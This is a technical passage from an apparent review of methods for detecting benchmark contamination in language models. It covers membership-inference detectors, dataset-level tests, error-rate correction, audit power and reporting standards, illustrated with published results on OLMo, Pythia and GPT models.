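The detectors score well in the mid-training column mainly because it includes GSM8K. Besides the AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K problems mentioned earlier, the better detectors averaged 0.90 on a post-training version with worked reasoning and 0.74 on similar material from MATH. They averaged only 0.61 on questions from a mathematics forum and 0.57 on mathematical web pages. Without the three sets of curated problems, the gap between the best and worst stages shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06. GSM8K was even easier to detect in the newer OLMo 3 models, where five detectors averaged 0.97 at 7 billion parameters and 0.99 at 32 billion.

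This is encouraging for benchmark auditors, who test this kind of text. Shi and colleagues argue that repetition doesn't explain the pattern, because the MATH items occurred only 1.5 times on average, while the much less detectable web pages occurred nine times. Their count of 1.25 for the reworked GSM8K items may be misleading, though, because the same questions had probably also appeared in mid-training in a different format.

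Even this benchmark's groups may not match perfectly. Shi and colleagues discarded candidate non-members if 20% or more of their 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that filtering only one group makes the two differ, and they cite work in which a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some splits made this way. The blind check on OLMo-Detect rules out such a large difference in word choice, but the non-members could still be slightly less formulaic, which would raise their loss.

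To test the effect of matching, Shi and colleagues also drew members at random for seven of the nine parts. This changed the AUC of raw loss by up to 0.29, PAC's by up to 0.20 and the neighbourhood attack's by up to 0.12. Comparing a text with its own copies seems to reduce the effect of mismatched groups. But the neighbourhood attack's largest change, 0.12, is larger than its 0.09 margin over chance in the matched comparison.

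A detector can also rank non-members above members on a particular kind of text. ReCaLL puts unrelated text in front of an item, on the assumption that this disrupts a model's predictions most for members. Its AUC on GSM8K was 0.10, probably because the added problems served as worked examples and helped the model predict the members instead. A threshold tested on web pages would have flagged mostly problems that weren't in the training data.

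### Why fine-tuning gives much higher numbers

Detectors do far better on fine-tuned models. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the detector was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on news summaries. Its AUC was 0.895 after one pass through the training data and 0.957 after three. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 54.1% of the summaries used in training after one pass and 90.2% after three.

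*Win-k* (2025) reports a similar rise for Pythia 160M on texts from the same collection. Before fine-tuning, the AUC was close to 0.5. This also serves as a blind check, because it shows the detector couldn't separate the two groups until the model had trained on one of them.

Three differences between fine-tuning and pretraining explain most of the gap:

- **Repetition.** Fine-tuning often takes several passes through the same texts, while a pretraining text may occur only once, which leaves a much weaker trace.
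- **Recency.** Researchers usually test a fine-tuned model straight after training. In CheckMIABench, the average member had come about 48,000 steps before the test, and later training weakens the trace.
- **The size of the training set.** A thousand questions of 100 tokens each make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens, but only one part in 100 million of a pretraining collection of 10 trillion.

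Fine-tuning can also create a false signal by changing the loss on items the model never saw. Shihab and colleagues checked for this by training Pythia 160M on the same background text with and without 200 reading-comprehension items. Exact copies of the items produced the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then copies with shuffled words. The apparent signal from training on the answers alone was baseline drift, as the comparison with the clean run showed.

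Accidental contamination usually resembles pretraining. A web scraper collects a few copies of the benchmark, and the model trains on each one once, among trillions of other tokens. An auditor who expects an AUC of 0.9 here because a fine-tuning study reported it will be far too confident in a clean result. Contamination resembles fine-tuning when benchmark items are in the instruction data or in a small collection used late in training. The GSM8K problems in OLMo 2 fall in between. About six copies of each appeared in a late training stage that used selected data, and they were fairly easy to detect.

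Even when contamination happens late, reinforcement learning afterwards can weaken the signal, as Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

Exposure to test items can raise a model's score even when it leaves only a weak trace. *Hubble* (2025), which introduced the paired models used by Wei and colleagues, reports that a single copy of the test items raised accuracy on three benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

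### Pooling the items of a benchmark

Defenders of these methods reply that weak signals can add up to strong evidence about a whole benchmark, even when results for single items are near chance. The exposure that matters most is also easier to detect, since popular benchmarks tend to occur many times in web data. Zawalski and colleagues make this argument with CoDeC, the dataset-level test described in the previous section, and Zhu and colleagues found detection feasible for sets of images but not for single images.

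Zarzecki and colleagues tested this reply on 25 models. They tried three methods, none of which uses altered copies:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** combines several membership scores and tests whether the suspect items look more like training data than a reference set of unseen items does.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** has a language model write the reference set, then tests whether membership scores help to separate real text from synthetic text better than the wording alone.
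- **CoDeC** scores a dataset by how an added example changes the model's confidence.

The table shows how many checks each method got right in two of the experiments. For comparison, it includes a made-up method that never flags anything.

| Method | Pythia, parts of the Pile (32 checks) | OLMo 2, three benchmarks (18 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | 12 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | 13 |
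| CoDeC | 16 | 9 |
| Never flagging | 16 | 15 |

LLM Dataset Inference supports the defenders' argument when its reference set is good. With held-out text from the Pile as the reference, it gave no false alarms on Pythia and missed only one of the four parts tested. But it wrongly flagged the training halves of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark, for all three sizes of OLMo 2, which had trained on neither. The reference sets there were the test halves, which may differ in difficulty or style. Pooling many items makes a small difference of this kind look as significant as real exposure.

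Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because 2,000 texts were too few to train a good writer for the reference set. A classifier could tell real from synthetic text by wording alone with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, which left little for the membership scores to add. When Zarzecki and colleagues used reference texts from a writer trained on nearly the full collections, those AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Most benchmarks don't have that much text. (On OLMo 2, the test half of GSM8K was too small to run the method at all, which accounts for three of the five checks it didn't get right.)

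CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile, including the held-out text. It can distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones, but it gave nearly the same score to two halves of a dataset when the model had trained on only one half. Zawalski and colleagues report near-perfect separation, but they compared different datasets, so their result doesn't show that the method can detect exposure to a particular test set.

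The methods also missed real exposure. LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag the training half of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for any of seven medical models. Among models with undisclosed training data, it flagged Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 on the training half of GSM8K, and Gemma 3 was the only family it didn't flag. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Gemma 3 probably wasn't trained on those problems, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence because the method missed the exposure to MedQA.

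The methods were right in 60% of the 335 checks. The difference score would have the same problem if an auditor pooled it over a benchmark, because it also needs matching reference items.

### When detectors disagree

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2025) compared five methods on eight benchmarks and four models, all now old: GPT-4, Claude 3, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The methods included Min-K%, the item-order test by Oren and colleagues, and a quiz in which the model has to pick the original item from a list that also contains three reworded copies. Rank correlations between methods ranged from −0.20 to 0.32, so a benchmark that looked suspicious by one method was hardly more likely to look suspicious by another. An auditor may therefore not be able to make up for the weakness of each method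 by running several and looking for agreement.

Some disagreement is expected because a model can memorise the wording of a question without memorising its place in the file, and several of the tests used only 10 to 100 items. The quiz is also biased, in the same way that an offset biases the difference score. GPT-4 picked the original 57% to 83% of the time, but Samuel and colleagues suspect that models often pick the original because the rewordings read less naturally.

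To create a case where the contamination was known, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 for three passes on parts of six benchmarks, replacing the original answers with worked reasoning. None of the five methods tracked how much of each benchmark the model had seen. The table shows the results of two methods before and after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Share trained on | Quiz accuracy, before and after | Min-K%, before and after |
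|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, test half | 100% | 0.29, 0.33 | 7.40, 5.46 |
| ARC-Challenge, training half | 50% | 0.27, 0.29 | 7.72, 5.94 |
| ARC-Challenge, test half | 0% | 0.25, 0.31 | 7.72, 5.99 |
| GSM8K, training half | 25% | 0.60, 0.37 | 7.87, 6.12 |
| GSM8K, test half | 0% | 0.62, 0.57 | 7.88, 6.23 |

On GSM8K, quiz accuracy fell sharply for the half that included trained items, the opposite of what the method assumes. Min-K% fell too. Its values are positive, which log-probabilities can't be, so they are almost certainly losses on the least probable tokens, and training should lower them. Samuel and colleagues call this fall counterintuitive as well, because they read the values as log-probabilities, which should rise with training.

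The loss fell almost as much on the halves the model hadn't trained on as on the halves it had. On GSM8K it fell by 1.75 on the training half and 1.65 on the test half, and on ARC-Challenge by 1.78 and 1.73. Nearly all of the change therefore came from the model adapting to the style of the benchmarks, not from memorising particular items. With a fixed threshold of 7, an auditor would have cleared all four halves before the fine-tuning and flagged all four afterwards, including the two the model had never seen.

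## From flagged items to a verdict on the benchmark

A detector flags some items that the model never saw and misses some that it did, so the flag rate can be far from the share of items that were in the training data. If that share is c, the flag rate combines correct flags on seen items with false flags on unseen ones:

flag rate = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR

Here TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for c gives

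c = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Shihab and colleagues trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

On benchmark A from the earlier examples, a threshold of 0.20 flags 6.7% of unseen items and 30.9% of memorised ones. A flag rate of 16.4% therefore means the model has memorised about 40% of the benchmark, and a rate of 6.7% means it has memorised none.

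The correction also magnifies errors, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. With 1,000 items, a flag rate of 16.4% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.242 raises this to 4.8 points, so the 95% interval for the share runs from about 31% to 49%. If the real false-positive rate were 9% instead of 6.7%, the estimated share would fall from 40% to 34%.

### PAC's case study

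Ye and colleagues used PAC, their method based on token swaps, to look for contamination in four OpenAI models. They reported these flag rates for GSM8K, for a second set of reasoning problems called AQuA, and for TOXIGEN, a machine-generated hate-speech dataset:

| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | TOXIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 95.3% of 1,319 | 89.8% of 254 | 45.5% of 178 |
| babbage-002 | 84.6% of 1,319 | 72.4% of 254 | 33.7% of 178 |
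| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.0% of 200 | 13.5% of 200 | 5.1% of 178 |
| GPT-4 | 64.0% of 50 | 34.0% of 50 | 6.7% of 178 |

They present these as rates of contamination. (Their text gives the highest figure as 91.4%, not 95.3%.)

In the same paper, Ye and colleagues tested thresholds for PAC by drawing random subsets of 10% to 50% of a labelled collection, choosing the threshold with the best F1 on each subset, and measuring accuracy. Accuracy was 65% on WikiMIA, 58% on StackMIAsub and 58% on a mixture of the two. About half the texts in each collection are members, so guessing would give about 50%. The chosen threshold varied little from subset to subset, which they take as evidence that a small amount of labelled data is enough to set it. But the subsets being compared came from the same collection, so the best threshold for GSM8K could still be quite different.

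When half the items are members, an accuracy of 65% means that the true-positive rate is 30 points above the false-positive rate. Suppose the true-positive rate is 65% and the false-positive rate is 35%. PAC flagged 95.3% of GSM8K items for davinci-002, so the share of GSM8K in that model's training data would be (95.3 − 35)/30, or about 200%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on AQuA, the share would be −72%. Both are impossible, so PAC can't have had these error rates on these datasets. For GPT-4, with 64% of items flagged, the share would be 97%, which is possible, but with only 50 items the 95% interval runs from about 50% to well past 100%.

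No other single pair of error rates fits the table either. The true-positive rate would have to be at least as high as the highest flag rate, and the false-positive rate no higher than the lowest. Such a detector would catch at least 95% of members and flag at most 5% of non-members, far better than the one Ye and colleagues measured. The error rates must therefore have differed between models or datasets.

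We can estimate what PAC's false-positive rate might have been for davinci-002 on GSM8K from its AUC for the same model on WikiMIA, which was 0.694. If PAC separated seen and unseen GSM8K items equally well, and the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a flag rate of 95.3% would fit either a fully contaminated benchmark with a false-positive rate of 83% or a completely clean one with a false-positive rate of 95.3%. In either case, PAC would flag more than four in five unseen items, and we could infer very little from the flag rate about the share of items the model had seen.

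The case study is not good evidence that these models were trained on GSM8K, though the benchmark has been public since 2021 and may well have been in their training data. Ye and colleagues don't give their threshold in the case study or the appendices. If they took it from WikiMIA or StackMIAsub, any difference in offset between those texts and maths problems would have shifted all the flag rates.

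### A paired test of originals and rephrasings

An auditor who only needs a verdict on the benchmark can avoid flagging items altogether. The simplest way is to compare each original with a rephrasing and test whether the average difference is above zero. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, proposed a test of this kind that uses the model's confidence instead of its loss:

1. Llama-2-Chat 7B rephrases each question. The correct answer stays the same.
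2. The model under test answers both versions.
3. For each version, the tester asks the model whether its answer is correct. The probability it gives to "Yes" is its confidence.
4. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher, on average, for the original questions. A p-value below 0.05 counts as contamination.

Zhang and colleagues use confidence instead of loss because a developer may have trained the model only on the answers, and an answer such as "B" is too short to give a reliable loss signal. Confidence is also easier to obtain from a closed model, because the tester needs the probability of only one generated word, not of every token in the question.

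To validate the test, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark released after both models. The test detected contamination on these questions in the trained models, but not on 400 other WMDP items or in either model before the extra training. When they applied the test to popular models and benchmarks, they found suspected contamination almost everywhere.

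They call the method "threshold free", arguing that scores vary too much between datasets and models for one threshold to suit them all. That argument is sound, but their test still has a fixed cut-off, because it compares the average difference with zero. This assumes that the offset is zero, meaning that a model with no exposure would be equally confident on both versions. The 400 clean items support this assumption for WMDP and two models. On another benchmark, the rephrasings might be less clear than the originals and lower the confidence of a model that has seen neither.

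### Why more items can make the answer worse

The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, and the standard error shrinks as the number of items grows. Suppose a model has never seen a benchmark, but clumsy rephrasings lower its confidence by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Items | t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
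| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 10 | below 10⁻²² |

The test clears the benchmark with 100 items but finds overwhelming evidence of contamination with 10,000, though the model hasn't changed. The p-value correctly shows that the difference isn't zero, but the rephrasing causes that difference.

Rephrasing a set of clean controls in the same way and subtracting their average difference from the benchmark's cancels the constant offset, which appears in both averages. The clean benchmark then has an expected difference of zero, however many items it has. With 1,000 benchmark items and 1,000 controls, the standard error is 0.20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.009. If exposure raised the model's average confidence by 0.03, t would be 3.4.

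The controls also limit the precision. With 100 controls, the standard error is 0.021 and the same exposure gives a t of only 1.4. The controls also have to match the benchmark. If their offset is 0.01 instead of 0.02, a bias of 0.01 remains, and with 10,000 items on each side, that bias alone gives a t of 3.5.

### Dataset inference

LLM Dataset Inference, one of the methods that Zarzecki and colleagues tested, compares the benchmark with clean reference items. It trains a simple classifier on one part of the data to combine each item's membership scores into a single number, then uses a t-test on the rest to check whether the benchmark's average is higher than the reference set's. Testing on separate data prevents chance differences that the classifier learned in training from being counted as evidence. An auditor could include the difference score as one of the membership scores.

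Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 items from each set to train the classifier and at least 1,000 texts for the test. They counted a p-value below 0.1 as detection, so even with a perfectly matched reference set, the test would falsely flag about one clean benchmark in ten.

An unmatched reference set can cause much worse errors. Besides the false alarms on MMLU and DROP described earlier, the method flagged the training half of the alignment data in all five base models of PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, even though those models hadn't yet gone through alignment. It also missed real exposure to two smaller instruction datasets, whose evaluation sets had about 1,600 and 1,150 examples.

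### How many items an audit needs

The power of an audit is the probability that it detects contamination when it exists. Shihab and colleagues calculate it from the share of exposed items, the number of items tested and an effect size e. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores.

If a share c of the benchmark was exposed, its average score rises by c × e standard deviations. The standard error of an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations, so the rise amounts to c × e × √m standard errors. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate to have 80% power, this has to reach about 2.49. The smallest share that the audit can reliably detect is therefore

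c = 2.49 / (e × √m)

The table shows this share for several effect sizes and numbers of items. The AUCs assume normal distributions with equal spread.

| Effect size | AUC | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

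Halving the smallest share of contaminated items that a test can detect takes four times as many items. A score with an AUC of 0.55, about what the neighbourhood attack achieved on OLMo 2's pretraining text, has an effect size of 0.18. On the 1,319 test items of GSM8K, a test using that score could reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least 38% of them.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the average score of unseen items exactly. If the auditor estimates it from n controls, 1/(1/m + 1/n) replaces m. An audit of 1,000 items with 250 controls is therefore only as powerful as an audit of 200 items with the average known exactly. At an effect size of 0.5, the smallest detectable share rises from 16% to 35%.

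A better score can improve the effect size, but only up to a point. Shihab and colleagues prove that for any test whatsoever,

power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½ × √((1 + c²ρ²)^m − 1)

where ρ measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items, taking into account everything the auditor can observe. (Formally, ρ² is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions.) No score can have an effect size above ρ. If ρ is 0.25 and 5% of 1,000 items are contaminated, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can have more than 26% power. If ρ is zero, exposure left no trace that the auditor can observe, and testing more items doesn't help.

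### When the formula is too optimistic

Shihab and colleagues checked the formula on small models, including GPT-2 and several Pythia models. They split collections of Wikipedia and news texts at random, continued training each model on one half, and built test sets in which 20% of the texts came from that half. Nine of their twelve combinations of model and collection passed checks for matching groups and stable scores. Under the formula, adjusted for the size of the control set, these nine needed between 14 and 72 items for 80% power. The measured power at those sizes ranged from 1% to 74%.

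The effect sizes carried over fairly well to new data in related runs, so poor estimates of them don't seem to be the main cause. More likely, averages over so few items don't follow a normal distribution closely enough, and the permutation test the researchers used is somewhat conservative. They didn't run the experiments that would separate these causes.

Simulating the audit worked better than using the formula. The researchers repeatedly drew artificial test sets from labelled calibration data, ran the planned test on each, and increased the number of items until the test's success rate reached the target. In eight of nine cases, the resulting sizes gave 79% to 92% power on new data. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target and so produced no recommended size, while the formula had given a size of 22 items, which yielded 1% power.

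The form in which the model saw the items also matters. In the earlier experiment with Pythia 160M, with each item inserted four times, the effect on average loss was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. By the formula, a test of 1,000 items could detect these kinds of contamination when they affected about 8%, 11% and 18% of the benchmark, respectively.

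### What a negative result means

Suppose an audit of 1,000 benchmark items and 1,000 controls, with an estimated effect size of 0.5, finds no significant difference. If the model had seen at least 22% of the benchmark items, in the way assumed when estimating the effect size, the audit would have had an 80% chance of detecting it. The result doesn't rule out contamination of 5% of the items, or of the whole benchmark by a route that leaves a weaker trace.

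Shihab and colleagues also developed a lower confidence bound on the contaminated share that makes few assumptions about the scores. In six trials with 512 items each, the bound was always zero, even when a substantial share of the items were members. Establishing a share of 10% would take roughly 14,000 to 79,000 items in each group, and the whole MMLU test set has about 14,000. A bound above zero would be strong evidence of contamination, but an auditor can't conclude anything from a bound of zero.

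Positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset requires a different test. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, start from the observation that the same documents tend to be hard to predict for two models that haven't seen the dataset. They ranked documents by the score of their least predictable tokens. The rankings from Pythia 410M had correlations of 0.68 to 0.84 with those from three larger Pythia models. After further training on the documents, these correlations fell to between 0.21 and 0.50.

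The test by Shetty and colleagues needs a reference model known to be clean. The tester trains a copy of it on the suspect data, while also training the copy to imitate the model under test. If the tested model's ranking agrees significantly more with the clean reference than with the exposed copy, the test counts this as evidence that the tested model was not trained on the suspect data. Shetty and colleagues report that 100 documents can be enough.

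A benchmark audit could use a model older than the benchmark as the clean reference. The test could still miss weak exposure. If the benchmark appeared only once among trillions of tokens in the training data, it would probably change the ranking very little, so the tested model's ranking might still match the reference's.

### Deleting the flagged items

After finding contamination, an auditor may want to delete the flagged items and recalculate the model's score. *When Benchmarks Leak* gives a formula for the score that remains:

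remaining score = [(1 − c)(1 − FPR) × U + c(1 − TPR) × S] / [(1 − c)(1 − FPR) + c(1 − TPR)]

U is the model's accuracy on unseen items, and S is its accuracy on seen items. The table uses the paper's example values, U = 50% and S = 90%, so a perfect correction would give 50%. The strong detector has the error rates that the paper reports for Min-K% on a deliberately contaminated model. The weak detector has the error rates of benchmark A with a calibrated threshold.

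| Share of items seen | No deletion | Strong detector (TPR 86%, FPR 10%) | Weak detector (TPR 26%, FPR 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| 30% | 62% | 53% | 60% |
| 60% | 74% | 58% | 72% |

The weak detector removes about 2 points of inflation when 30% of the items are contaminated. The strong detector still leaves 8 points of inflation when 60% of the items are contaminated.

The formula also assumes that the deleted items are typical of their group, but loss-based scores tend to flag easy questions. Suppose the strong detector's false flags fall on unseen items that the model answers correctly 80% of the time, instead of 50%. Accuracy on the remaining unseen items is then about 47%, so deletion makes the model look worse than it is. Deletion also means that two models with different flagged items are no longer evaluated on the same questions.

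### Limiting the contamination that remains

Newer methods aim to limit the share of contaminated items in the retained set. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, combine several detectors and prove that this share stays below a level the user chooses. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* extends the idea to comparing several models on a single set of items.

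The second method treats every item as contaminated until the evidence suggests otherwise. For each model, it ranks each item among known members instead of clean controls, so a low p-value means that few known members look this clean. It then takes each item's highest p-value across the models, so an item needs a low p-value for every model to be kept, and applies a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which items to keep. The highest of several p-values is rarely low by chance, so using it directly would discard too many clean items. The method estimates how much stricter the highest p-value makes the selection and compensates.

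Filtering separately for each model and then combining the results doesn't give the same protection as the joint method. In a simulation with four models and a target of 10%, keeping only the items that passed for all four left a set that was 36.6% contaminated. Keeping items that passed for at least one model left 76.3% contamination, compared with 3.8% for the joint method.

The protection requires discarding many clean items. On passages from scientific papers, with the same target, the joint method retained 44.7% of the clean items, compared with 9.4% without the compensation step. The guarantee also depends on known members that resemble the benchmark's contaminated items. If the known members appeared fifty times in the training data and the benchmark appeared once, the benchmark's contaminated items would look clean by comparison, and too many of them would remain.

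### What to report

A reader can judge a contamination verdict only if the auditor reports how they reached it. The table lists what the auditor should report, with entries for a hypothetical audit of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 law exam questions.

| What to report | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Augmentation | 25 copies of each question, each with one word replaced by a masked language model; numbers, legal terms and answers unchanged |
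| Score | Mean loss on the copies minus loss on the original, not divided by the spread; question text only, without a chat format |
| Controls | 1,999 questions from exams held after the model's release; a text-only classifier separates them from the benchmark with an AUC of 0.51 |
| Threshold and its origin | 0.21, the 100th-highest control score, fixed before scoring the benchmark |
| Error rates | FPR 5% (probably between 4.1% and 6.0%); TPR 26%, measured on 500 other new questions after training a copy of the model on them once |
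| Power | 80% for a contaminated share of about 10%, counting near-duplicate questions as one item |
| Neighbouring thresholds | Flag rate, error rates and estimated share at 0.16 and 0.26 |

The auditor finds the following:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Flag rate | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.6% | 46.0% | 20.9% | 23% |
| 0.21 | 5.0% | 26.0% | 9.2% | 20% |
| 0.26 | 1.8% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 19% |

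The flag rate changes fivefold across these thresholds, while the estimated share hardly changes. If the estimates had been 5%, 20% and 60%, at least one of the error rates would probably have been wrong for this benchmark. A verdict could read:

> The model's training data probably included about a fifth of the 1,000 questions, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 30%. The average difference score was 0.070 on the benchmark and 0.050 on the controls (p < 0.001). The estimated share was between 19% and 23% at all three thresholds. We assumed that exposure left as strong a trace as one round of extra training did in our trial; if the trace was weaker, the share is higher. About 40 of the 92 flagged questions are probably false positives, so they are not a reliable list of contaminated items. We did not measure whether exposure raised the model's exam score.
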